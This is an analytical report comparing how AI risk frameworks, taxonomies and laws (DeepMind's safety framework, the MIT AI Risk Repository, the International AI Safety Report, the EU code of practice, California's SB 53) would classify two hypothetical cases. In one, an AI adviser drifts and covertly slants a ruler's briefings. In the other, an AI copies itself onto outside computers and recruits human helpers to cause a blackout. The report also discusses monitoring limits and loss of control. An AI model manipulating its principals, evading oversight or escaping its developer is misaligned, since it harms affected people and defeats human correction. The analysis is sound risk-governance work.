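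The heading a case falls under affects which remedies are suggested for it. The safeguards Google DeepMind lists against misuse include training a model to refuse, verifying users, moderating accounts and fixing the weaknesses people exploit to get past refusals. Most of these protect the world from the user, but in the busy version of the steered ruler, the user himself needs protection. He would pass verification, and he never asks for anything the model should refuse.

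The framework also recommends fairly modest security for manipulative models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and partly because society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The first reason fits the steered ruler, whose decline takes six years. The second is less reassuring, because a private briefing with one reader may go unchallenged, while a false story that reaches millions of voters also reaches journalists and opponents who can challenge it.

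Google DeepMind tests more than what a model can do on request. A March 2026 post describes a study that measured both how well AI manipulation works and how prone models are to it (Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each participant to a comparison group without AI, a model with "explicit steering" or a model with "non-explicit steering". Afterwards they measured attitudes again, along with behaviour. A measure of how readily a model manipulates people is relevant to the adviser, since nobody told it to slant anything. But the post describes the manipulation level as a way to track abilities that people could misuse.

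Google DeepMind's treatment of misalignment has changed more. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 in February 2025, it proposed automated monitoring to catch models using their reasoning illicitly. It didn't expect this monitoring to remain sufficient if models became much better at such reasoning. Version 3.0 set out two levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, nobody can rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. At the second, nobody can rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs. Google DeepMind called both levels illustrative and gave no rule for deciding when the risk was acceptable.

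In version 3.1, misalignment shares a domain with the risks of models that speed up AI research. This version keeps the first of the two levels almost word for word, under the name "Stealth and Situational Awareness", and drops the second. The remaining level now has a process for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable, but it belongs to a new, lower class of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The critical levels in this domain are defined by how much a model speeds up or automates AI research. Google DeepMind expects misalignment, misuse and structural risks to become more serious at those levels, but structural risks have no level of their own.

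Under these rules, misuse tests cover the adviser's skill at changing the ruler's mind, and misalignment tests cover its ability to hide what it is doing. An adviser that persuaded him openly, with one-sided but accurate briefings, might never reach the stealth level. Reviewers would have to combine the results themselves to see that the model was persuasive and had aims of its own.

The company's latest safety reports keep the same division. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses harmful manipulation under misuse. A separate part on loss of control includes an alignment assessment, with a section on cheating and overreach. Shah and colleagues had divided loss of control among three areas eighteen months earlier, but it now has its own heading. This brings the reports closer to schemes that sort by outcome and would give an investigator a more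 obvious place to start with the case of the steered ruler.

The gap around the developer's own intent remains. Version 3.1 requires safeguards against misuse only when people outside Google get access to a model. For misuse by insiders, the company relies on ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, which it considers sufficient for now. The misalignment rules also cover high-risk uses inside the company. If the ruler's ministry adopted the same framework for an adviser it built itself, it would have to check whether the system might undermine the ministry's control, but not whether officials should be using the system to choose whom to arrest.

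Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety that no safeguard has reduced. This is sensible when the danger comes from a criminal or from the model alone, but in the ruler's country the warning would go to a government whose leader learns about most things from the adviser's morning briefing.

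## The MIT AI Risk Repository and other schemes that describe a risk on several dimensions

A taxonomy can also record several facts about each risk, such as who caused it, whether they meant to and when it happened, instead of assigning it to a category such as misuse. It might then not need a separate category for a ruler who signs the orders of a drifting AI adviser, because the recorded facts could describe that case. Slattery and colleagues take this approach in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and Chin takes it further with seven dimensions for catastrophic risks.

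### A database of other people's taxonomies

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the repository. In April 2024 they searched an index of academic research and seven preprint servers for works that classify AI risks. Including works found through citations and experts' suggestions, they had 17,288 documents. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices put the most promising documents first. The reviewers stopped screening once several checks suggested that they had found nearly everything relevant, and they kept 43 documents.

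They then copied each taxonomy's categories and subcategories, as close to word for word as they could, and counted each one as a risk. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks. Version 3, in April 2025, had 1,612 from 65 taxonomies, and version 4, in December 2025, has the current total of 1,725 from 74. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists Chin's paper among the nine additions to version 4.

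The repository's total counts entries, so a danger listed in several taxonomies is counted several times. For example, 56% of the taxonomies have at least one entry on leaks of private information. Percentages from the database therefore measure how often people write about a risk, not how likely or severe it is.

### Three questions about cause and a list of subjects

To sort the entries by cause, Slattery and colleagues started with Yampolskiy's table of pathways to dangerous AI. They tried it on a sample of risks, changed it where entries didn't fit, and repeated this until the scheme was stable. The resulting "causal taxonomy" classifies each entry on three dimensions.

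| Field | What it records | Share of coded entries |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Whether the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Whether the risk occurs before or after people start using the system | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

Under the definition of intent, harm can count as intentional if somebody expected it but did not want it. This arguably includes harm caused by the kind of company that Critch and Russell call willfully indifferent.

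A separate "domain taxonomy" sorts the same entries by subject. It has seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, divided into 24 subdomains. At least four subdomains could cover part of the steered ruler case: surveillance and influence at scale, loss of human agency, centralization of power, and AI that pursues its own goals.

The last of these is also the closest match for the human proxies. Slattery and colleagues' description mentions misaligned systems that persuade or manipulate people into doing harmful things, such as giving the system resources or weapons. It also lists goal drift among the causes of misalignment. The subdomains can overlap in subject, but coders had to put each entry in the single most relevant one.

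### One code for two causes

An early draft of the causal taxonomy let coders mark a cause as "both" internal and external to the AI system. The example was an AI that people program to seek independence and that then starts to improve itself. But the coders found "cause" too broad to apply, so they replaced it with "actor" and reduced the choices to AI, human and other. A reviewer then objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The field became "entity" as a result.

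Under the coding rule in the final version, an entry relevant to more than one answer gets "other". The entity is therefore "other" if a source describes a risk that a person and an AI system cause together. Slattery and colleagues' main definition is consistent with this, because it covers risks that arise from interaction between people and AI, but it also covers risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. One of their examples of "other" is a sentence saying that the complex software used to build language models could bring threats, without specifying who would exploit the software. The definition on the repository's website doesn't mention interaction.

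Slattery and colleagues' breakdown suggests that many of the "other" entries don't describe shared causes, though it is hard to tell how many do. Of the 20% of entries with "other" as the entity, more than half also have "other" as the intent, which usually means that the source left the intention unclear or covered both intentional and unintentional risks. "Other" is most common in the subdomain on loss of human agency, at 50%, compared with 18% for AI pursuing its own goals. One reason may be that handing over decisions involves both a person who delegates and a system that decides.

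One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team where that seemed useful, so there is no figure for how often two coders would have agreed. The high agreement that Slattery and colleagues report, such as 21 out of 23 in a trial, was on which documents to include, not on how to code entries. They acknowledge that coding each entry twice would have reduced the risk of error, and that they haven't tested whether outsiders can apply the scheme reliably.

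The coders also coded each risk as its source presented it and tried not to infer more. If a source described the ruler's case as a dictator using AI to jail his critics, they would code the entity as human. If it described an AI adviser manipulating a president into jailing his critics, they would code the entity as AI. The same events could therefore get different codes depending on the description, and neither code would be "other".

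### Critch, Hendrycks and DeepMind in the database

The repository includes the taxonomies by Critch and Russell and by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. It doesn't include Shah and colleagues' four areas, although it has several earlier papers from Google DeepMind.

Neither of the two included taxonomies has an entry whose entity is coded as "other". The entity field records only whether people or AI systems caused the harm, so a harm caused by a dozen contractors could still be coded as "human". This may explain why Critch and Russell's taxonomy has no "other" entries, even though its Type 1 covers harms for which no single group is accountable.

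The subjects assigned to Critch and Russell's entries are weapons and mass harm, competition, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. None is under loss of human agency or AI pursuing its own goals, although "The Corrupt Mediator" and "The Production Web" involve both. This is probably because coders extracted the categories but not the stories that illustrate them. An entry for "worse than expected" leaves out one of that category's examples, software that makes governments dependent on it.

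Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's entries include AI pursuing its own goals, surveillance, power centralization and competition. None is under loss of human agency, although the paper discusses enfeeblement. If a coder extracted enfeeblement as a separate risk, it must be under another subject, perhaps competition.

### The same questions about real incidents

The causal taxonomy classifies possible risks, but researchers now use it for harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, includes the taxonomy's codes for 988 incidents. The entity is AI in 699 of them, human in 281 and "other" in only 8. The harm is unintentional in 560, intentional in 416 and "other" in 12. It occurred after deployment in 958.

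Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that his tool uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, to summarise each incident, choose the codes and give a short justification that people can check.

Less than 1% of these incidents have "other" as the entity, compared with 20% of the risks in the repository. News reports are usually more specific than taxonomies, which probably explains some of the difference. The instructions may explain more of it, because they define the entity as the *main* cause. A voice-cloning scam needs both the scammer's plan and the AI's output, but the scammer is easily classified as the main cause. Slattery and colleagues use the same wording in their supplement, so their scheme has one rule that assigns a mixed case to its main cause and another that assigns it to "other" because more than one answer applies.

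The choice of rule also affects trends. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and manipulation. A coder who treated a scammer and his voice-cloning software as joint causes might have found a rise in "other" instead.

There is little evidence on how accurate the machine coding is. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that its severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, but he gives no such figure for the entity field. The *Incident Timeline* reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article will follow. Another page from the same project, *How is AI harming us?*, says that a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

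*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports how well raters agreed, though on a different task, deciding whether incidents match a chosen topic. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, pairs of people averaged 0.56, and pairs of a person and a language model averaged 0.69. There were too few pairs to show that the model is better than people. Still, people disagreed quite often even about whether a case was on topic, and deciding who caused it is probably harder.

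Other projects have adapted the coding in ways that could hide mixed cases. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), researchers had a language model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This filters out random errors, but not mistakes the model makes consistently. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, drops "other" and assigns each incident to exactly one of eight types, based on two options each for entity, intent and timing. The steered ruler would have to be classified as either human or AI causation.

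### Chin's seven dimensions

Unlike the repository, Chin's scheme lets an analyst classify the entity as a "combination of humans and AI", as well as humans or AI. Chin notes that there is a wide spectrum between humans and AI because AI systems can have different degrees of autonomy.

Chin applies the scheme to six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. Chin classifies sudden and gradual loss of control differently on most dimensions.

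| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intended or unintended harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Harm from an AI system's abilities or from its failures | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI or a combination | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
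| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback loops and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved or to third parties | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | First-order |

These answers come from Chin's summary. Chin's fuller discussion of gradual loss of control instead lists both competency and order as "variable", so even the scheme's own author didn't settle on one answer.

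The dimensions are meant to help people find remedies. For instance, Chin suggests checking who the customers are if harm is intentional, and using safety methods designed for complex systems if it is non-linear. Chin doesn't classify any of the six risks as a "combination of humans and AI", so the paper has no example of that answer in use. The remedy it lists for combinations is "frameworks for human-AI collaboration". That might help a doctor work with a diagnostic tool, but it wouldn't help with the ruler and his adviser, because the harm there comes from how well they work together.

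### From hazard to harm

Chin's other tool is the pathway model, a flowchart that starts with a hazard and follows it through an event to its consequences. In the biological weapons example, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design. A malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a pathogen, and many people are injured or die. An analyst can look for a safeguard at each step, from limiting what the tool can do to containing the outbreak.

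In sudden loss of control, one AI system becomes superintelligent and competently takes actions that lead to catastrophe, whether or not it intends one. Chin takes the pathway from a work of fiction in which the system creates bioweapons, builds drones and kills everyone. Most of the safeguards have to be applied early, such as stopping development before models can automate too much AI research.

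Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control starts with AI systems that are good at many kinds of work. People lose their jobs to these systems, can no longer afford basic needs and lose their autonomy. Since most people want capable AI, Chin expects the safeguards to come later, in how society adopts the technology and provides for people. Chin compares this pathway to the 2010 flash crash, which followed years of growing reliance on automated trading.

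Chin's example of sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, when the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36% in 1970, but he could do little to stop the military. In Chin's view, an established system quickly lost control to a powerful actor with different aims. The coup's secrecy made it hard to prevent, and it was also hard to reverse. Chin acknowledges that people carried out the entire coup, but suggests that a misaligned AI system might organise something similar remotely.

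That possibility closely resembles the human proxies. An AI system that organised a coup remotely would presumably need soldiers, who would know that they were overthrowing a government even if they didn't know whose plan it was. In that case, "Combination" seems a better answer than "AI". The comparison fits the steered ruler much less well, because he stays in office and doesn't notice that he is being steered, whereas Allende knew he had lost his office.

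### Coding the steered ruler

The answers below are for the darker version of the scenario, in which the ruler brought in the adviser to jail his opponents. They assume that a private company built the adviser, that it is now the sixth year, and that the adviser knows it is steering the ruler. Neither Slattery and colleagues nor Chin discusses this case, so all the answers are inferred.

| Scheme and field | Answer | Reason |
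|---|---|---|
| Repository: entity | Other | Each arrest needs the adviser's draft and the ruler's signature |
| Repository: intent | Intentional | Both expect the arrests to serve their aims |
| Repository: timing | After deployment | The ruler has used the system for six years |
| Repository: subject | AI pursuing its own goals | This subdomain covers goal drift |
| Chin: intent | Intentional | Both pursue the arrests on purpose |
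| Chin: competency | Competent | The adviser succeeds at something its developer doesn't want |
| Chin: entity | Combination of humans and AI | Both contribute to each arrest |
| Chin: polarity | Single-agent | Only one AI system is involved |
| Chin: linearity | Non-linear | Alarming briefings earn better ratings, which lead to more alarming briefings |
| Chin: reach | Externalized | The journalists had no part in using the system |
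| Chin: order | First-order | The arrests follow directly from the orders |

Some of these answers are debatable. The drift enters through updates that the company trains before releasing them, and Slattery and colleagues admit that continual retraining doesn't fit neatly into "before" and "after". A coder could also choose surveillance or loss of human agency as the repository's subject if either seemed more relevant. As for reach, Chin's definition points to "externalized", but Chin calls biological attacks "internalized" even though most victims would be bystanders.

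The first two years are easier to code. Chin says that AI-enabled surveillance and control, which could help authoritarian regimes, has similar dimensions to a biological attack, where the harm is intentional and the entity is human. That description comes close to covering a ruler whose adviser still does as he asks. By the sixth year, the case has features of both sudden and gradual loss of control. One AI system pursues its own aims, as in sudden loss, but the change takes years and involves feedback, as in gradual loss.

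### Shared control and the entity field

Using several dimensions solves part of the problem, because a coder can record that the ruler's case involves deliberate harm, a capable system and a feedback loop without first deciding whether it is misuse or misalignment. Chin's "combination" also shows that both a person and an AI system played a part, which "other" doesn't.

But neither answer describes how they share control. In the human proxies scenario, the engineer who helps an AI system black out a city would also be part of a "combination", but he knows he is helping it. The ruler doesn't know that he is helping the adviser, so a warning could change what he does, but it wouldn't change what the engineer does.

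The intent field has a related problem, because it allows only one answer for everyone involved. If the adviser's slant is just a habit, the ruler intends the arrests but the adviser intends nothing. Under the repository's rule for multiple answers, both entity and intent become "other", which is also how a coder would record a sentence that identifies neither the cause nor the intention. A simple improvement would be to record intent separately for each entity: "human, intentional" for the ruler and "AI, unintentional" for the adviser.

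Even that wouldn't show what each of them contributed. Chin's pathway models show this better, because an analyst can write down who acts at each step. In the ruler's case, the company releases an update without checking for drift, the adviser writes a slanted briefing, the ruler signs an order and the police make an arrest. Each step suggests a different safeguard, such as an audit of the update, a second source of advice for the ruler, or a judge who must approve arrests. But a pathway describes one scenario in detail, so it can't replace short codes for comparing 1,725 risks.

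## Categories used by governments: the International AI Safety Report, the EU code of practice and California's SB 53

In the European Union and California, official definitions help determine what an AI developer has to assess before it releases a model and what it has to report when something goes wrong. In the MIT repository, by contrast, a coder who can't tell whether a person or an AI system caused a harm can enter "other", and no company has to do anything as a result.

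The International AI Safety Report imposes no legal obligations, but its categories have wide official backing. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries. None of these official texts discusses the steered ruler or the human proxies, so all the placements below are inferences.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

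The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks, into three categories.

| Category | Meaning | Risks covered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to cause harm intentionally | Criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | A system fails to operate as its developer or user intended | Unreliable behaviour, loss of control |
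| Systemic risks | The spread of AI changes how people behave or how society works | Effects on jobs, risks to human autonomy |

The scheme resembles Grey and Segerie's, but its "malfunctions" category is broader than their "misalignment" category. Malfunctions include a chatbot inventing a legal precedent as well as a system resisting shutdown.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition (2025) covered.

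The definition of malicious use doesn't mention the developer's intent, so it covers a ministry that both builds the adviser and uses it to jail critics. This case fits none of Shah and colleagues' four areas.

### Loss of control as a malfunction

The International AI Safety Report describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It classifies this as a malfunction, mainly because the usual worry is a misaligned system.

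The International AI Safety Report also discusses people who direct a system to undermine human control. They might want to cause harm, believe that humans should have less control over AI, or be so attached to AI systems that they want to free them from restrictions. A system that escaped control on such a person's instructions would be doing what its user intended, so it wouldn't be malfunctioning by the report's definition. Shah and colleagues would call this misuse. The heading "malfunctions" therefore doesn't reliably show who caused a loss of control.

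A loss of control would require an AI system that has the necessary capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully, in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues assess the setting by how critical the system's surroundings are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it is allowed to do.

The ruler's adviser works in a very critical setting and has influence through its daily contact with the ruler. It has few permissions and can't arrest anyone or appoint a judge, so a reviewer who looked mainly at permissions might conclude that it was fairly safe. A careful reviewer could still notice the danger, because Bengio and colleagues count personalised interactions as a form of access.

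Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects. They define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so the adviser can count as deceptive without a plan if it slants its briefings out of habit.

### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* explains more fully how people might lose control without a system taking it from them. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, such as by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and no longer meaningfully oversee them. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to check. Or people may trust the systems so much that they stop checking, and nobody requires them to check.

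That last possibility fits the busy ruler in his third year quite well. He relies on the two-page briefing and trusts it, and no rule requires him to compare it with the ministries' reports.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, after several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

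Two other experiments they cite are closer to what the adviser does. In one, 1,506 people wrote about social media with slanted AI suggestions. Their own beliefs moved 13 percentage points towards the AI's slant, and fewer than 30% of them noticed it. In the other, which tested sabotage, 108 people worked with documents of about 40,000 words for half an hour, and the AI's influence raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. Neither experiment resembles six years in a head of government's office, where rivals and ministers might contradict the briefings, but they do show that a person can make the final decision without noticing how the AI has influenced it.

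By the sixth year, the case looks more like active than passive loss of control, because the adviser's briefings discredit the people who might check it. The ruler would have moved from one to the other without noticing any change in his working day.

Neither kind of loss of control fits the scenario perfectly. Bengio and colleagues' glossary attributes passive loss of control to the "broad adoption" of AI systems, and one adviser in one office isn't broad adoption. The 2025 description has no such limit. The general definition of loss of control also requires that systems operate outside *anyone's* control. The ruler has lost control of his adviser, but the company that built it could still correct or withdraw it if somebody there discovered the drift. On a strict reading, the scenario is an early stage of loss of control, which becomes complete only if nobody can realistically intervene.

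### One briefing in three chapters

The distinction between active and passive loss of control also affects how a case is categorized. The 2026 edition still classifies active loss of control as a malfunction. It mentions passive loss of control only in the glossary and in a footnote, which refers readers to the section on human autonomy, under systemic risks.

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It requires authenticity, meaning that a person's motives are their own and not the product of manipulation, and agency, meaning that the person can carry out their choices. The steered ruler keeps most of his agency, since the police carry out the orders he signs, but he loses his authenticity. The figurehead at the electricity board may keep his authenticity if he chose the role freely.

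The International AI Safety Report covers manipulation in its own section, under malicious use. It defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, which doesn't require a malicious human. The section concentrates on people who misuse AI to manipulate others, but it also covers unintended effects. For example, training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating its users. The report also notes that manipulation could help an AI system escape oversight in a loss-of-control scenario.

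A single slanted briefing could thus be relevant to all three categories. The report cross-references its sections and does not require readers to choose one category.

The report makes no policy recommendations and its classifications have no legal effect, but its sections on loss of control and human autonomy discuss different remedies. Those for loss of control include tools for examining a model's internal workings and AI systems that help people oversee other AI systems. Those for human autonomy include making people more accountable for their decisions and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A drill in the ruler's office might put a false claim in a briefing to see whether anyone caught it. This could show that he had stopped checking, but not why the adviser's briefings were slanted, so his office would need remedies from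 both sections.

The case with human proxies is easier to classify. A system that copies itself onto outside computers and prepares a blackout is a case of active loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues count persuasion and delegating tasks among the capabilities relevant to it. Their evidence, which runs to late 2025, suggests why such a system might use human helpers. Models at that time couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which a paid worker could pass easily. The engineer who wants the blackout for his own reasons would make it a case of malicious use as well.

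### The systemic risks in the EU code

The EU's AI Act sets legal obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to comply. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool developed by 13 independent experts with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

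The underlying law is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's power to request information, demand access to models or have them recalled began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Act define "systemic" risks differently. The report uses the term for risks that come from AI's spread through society, while the Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from very capable models. Active loss of control is therefore classified as a malfunction in the report and as a systemic risk in the EU.

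CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions harm to democratic processes as an example. Such harm could include the postponed election in the steered ruler scenario, even if none of the four named risks covered it.

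### What it means to lose the ability to direct a model

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety engineering paper, quotes both the EU code's and the International AI Safety Report's definitions of loss of control. The code's definition refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception and power-seeking behaviour.

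These causes fit the ruler's adviser, but the core of the definition is harder to apply. The ruler's staff could switch the adviser off, and the company modifies it every few months. People have lost only the ability to direct it reliably, since it no longer does what either the ruler or the company wants. This is a loss of control if the "or" in the definition means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, but not if people must lose all three. The first reading makes more sense for a risk assessment, because a company shouldn't wait until nobody can shut its model down.

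The definition also depends on whether people are able to direct an AI, while passive loss of control is largely about people no longer bothering to. Suppose the adviser had never drifted and the ruler signed whatever it wrote. The code's definition wouldn't cover this case, because he could still direct the adviser if he tried, but the 2025 account of passive loss of control would.

The adviser also fits naturally under harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's framework places manipulation under misuse, but a company that follows the EU code has to assess both manipulation and loss of control, whichever category it thinks fits the adviser better. The code's glossary defines deception much as Bengio and colleagues do, and the definition doesn't require that a person ordered the deception.

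For each risk they identify, companies must write scenarios of how it could occur. They then estimate its likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. They repeat this process until every risk is acceptable. A mixed case like the steered ruler's can therefore require two assessments. A company could write one scenario in which a foreign agency uses the model to mislead a head of government, and another in which the model misleads him without being instructed to. Many of the same persuasion tests would apply to both, but only the second would lead the company to look for drift.

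The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) mixes people and AI more directly in its treatment of security. It defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by humans, AI models or AI systems with access to an organisation's sensitive resources. Its examples include disgruntled employees and models that smuggle out their own weights. If a misaligned model recruited an employee of its developer to help it escape, as in Shah and colleagues' example, both would be insider threats, so the company could plan its defences without first deciding which was the real attacker.

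### Reports after an incident

The EU code of practice classifies incidents by the harm they cause, regardless of whether they involved misuse or misalignment. Signatories must send a first report within a fixed number of days of learning that their model was involved.

| Harm | Days to first report | Possible match in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | The citywide blackout, if it does lasting damage |
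| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 | The AI system's copies on outside computers |
| A person's death | 10 | A hospital patient who dies in the blackout |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 | The arrest of journalists in an EU country |

The model's involvement can be direct or indirect, so a human proxy, such as a worker who plugs in the cables or an engineer who opens a substation, doesn't remove the company's duty to report. The company must report even without proof if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm.

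A single attack could meet several of these conditions. The company would then have to meet the earliest deadline, but it wouldn't necessarily need to run separate investigations. It has to describe the chain of events, and its final report must analyze the root cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs people gave it and any safeguards that failed. An honest report on the blackout would have to describe both the AI system's plan and what its helpers did.

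The steered ruler is a harder case because the deadline depends on what the company knows. Under the code, companies are supposed to look for incidents in police reports, the news, social media and research. In this scenario, the police reports would describe arrests ordered by a head of government, and the police would have no reason to mention his office software. The company might never suspect anything and so have nothing to report.

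If the ruler's ministry builds the adviser itself, there may be no duty, because the safety chapter applies to companies that provide the most advanced models on the EU market. If the ministry builds it on a commercial model, the model's provider still has duties but may know even less about what happens in the ruler's office.

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

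- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Most of the harm in the steered ruler scenario is outside this definition. The journalists are in prison but not seriously injured, false imprisonment isn't one of the listed crimes, and the damage builds up over six years of separate orders.

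Suppose the AI adviser exaggerates the danger of a demonstration, the ruler signs an order to clear the square, and the police kill 60 people. This is a single incident with enough deaths to meet the law's threshold, but the adviser only drafted the order, and a human reviewed it. A court could still find that the ruler's oversight wasn't "meaningful", because everything he knew about the demonstration came from the adviser. The law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't specify how much a person must understand for their approval to count as meaningful oversight.

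The condition about evading control fits better, because the ruler is the user and an adviser that hides its aims from him is arguably evading his control. The definition doesn't require the model to have a plan, although "evading" is an odd word for a bias learned from ratings.

If the police had killed the same 60 people in the first two years of the darker version, none of the three conditions would clearly apply. The adviser would have been under its user's control, and the user would have wanted the result. SB 53 covers AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts without supervision, but it may not cover a ruler who closely supervises an AI that helps him with ordinary violence.

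### When a person carries out the act

Suppose the blackout in the human proxies scenario kills more than 50 people. If the AI system shuts down the grid through a cyberattack that nobody supervises, the case clearly meets the condition about oversight. The condition is harder to apply if the engineer opens the substation and throws the switches by hand.

A developer could argue that the engineer committed the harmful act, and that his part in it was a human intervention. Both arguments have good replies. Criminal law commonly holds people responsible for killings they arrange through someone else, so the AI system's planning might itself be conduct that would count as murder if a human did it. The engineer also helps the system without supervising it, and the paid workers don't know it exists. The reply to the second argument is weakest on the word "intervention", which could mean any human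 involvement or only involvement that might have stopped the harm. The narrower meaning fits better beside "oversight" and "supervision".

The argument may not matter much in this case. The AI system has put copies of itself where its developer can't reach them, so it has evaded the developer's control whether or not a human triggered the copying. That condition doesn't depend on what the helpers knew or intended.

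The three official texts each describe loss of control differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition that people could widely act on, either in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The case of a ruler steered by AI fits California's description of loss of control most easily, because it is enough for one user to lose control. However, California's threshold for harm excludes most versions of this case.

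### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers of frontier models. Latham & Watkins explain in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that these developers must have procedures for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a developer's published framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The critical safety incidents that developers must report include loss of control.

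A developer has the same duties whether a case meets one or two of the conditions for catastrophic risk. If the blackout involves both unsupervised killing and a model that has escaped its developer, the developer still has one framework to follow and one incident to report. The developer's plans for catastrophic risk don't have to cover a case that meets none of the conditions, like the supervised violence in the ruler's first two years, even if it has just as many victims.

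The law also covers models that developers use only internally, where an AI system might first find people to act for it. According to a California Legislature analysis, developers don't have to publish their risk assessments for these models, but they must give confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The amendments that set these terms also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for the largest AI companies.

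These duties concern the developer and its model, so they don't apply to the engineer who helps cause the blackout or to the figurehead at the electricity board. Prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary criminal law. The engineer would probably be guilty because he knew what he was doing. The figurehead's guilt would depend on what he knew, and the worker who plugged in the cables would probably have committed no crime.

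## Human takeover and AI takeover: sorting by who ends up with power

Researchers who study how AI could help someone seize power usually sort outcomes by who holds power afterwards. They call the outcome a human takeover if a person or a small group holds power, and an AI takeover if AI systems do. They can make this distinction without considering what a model did or whether a human supervised it, the two factors that California's law depends on.

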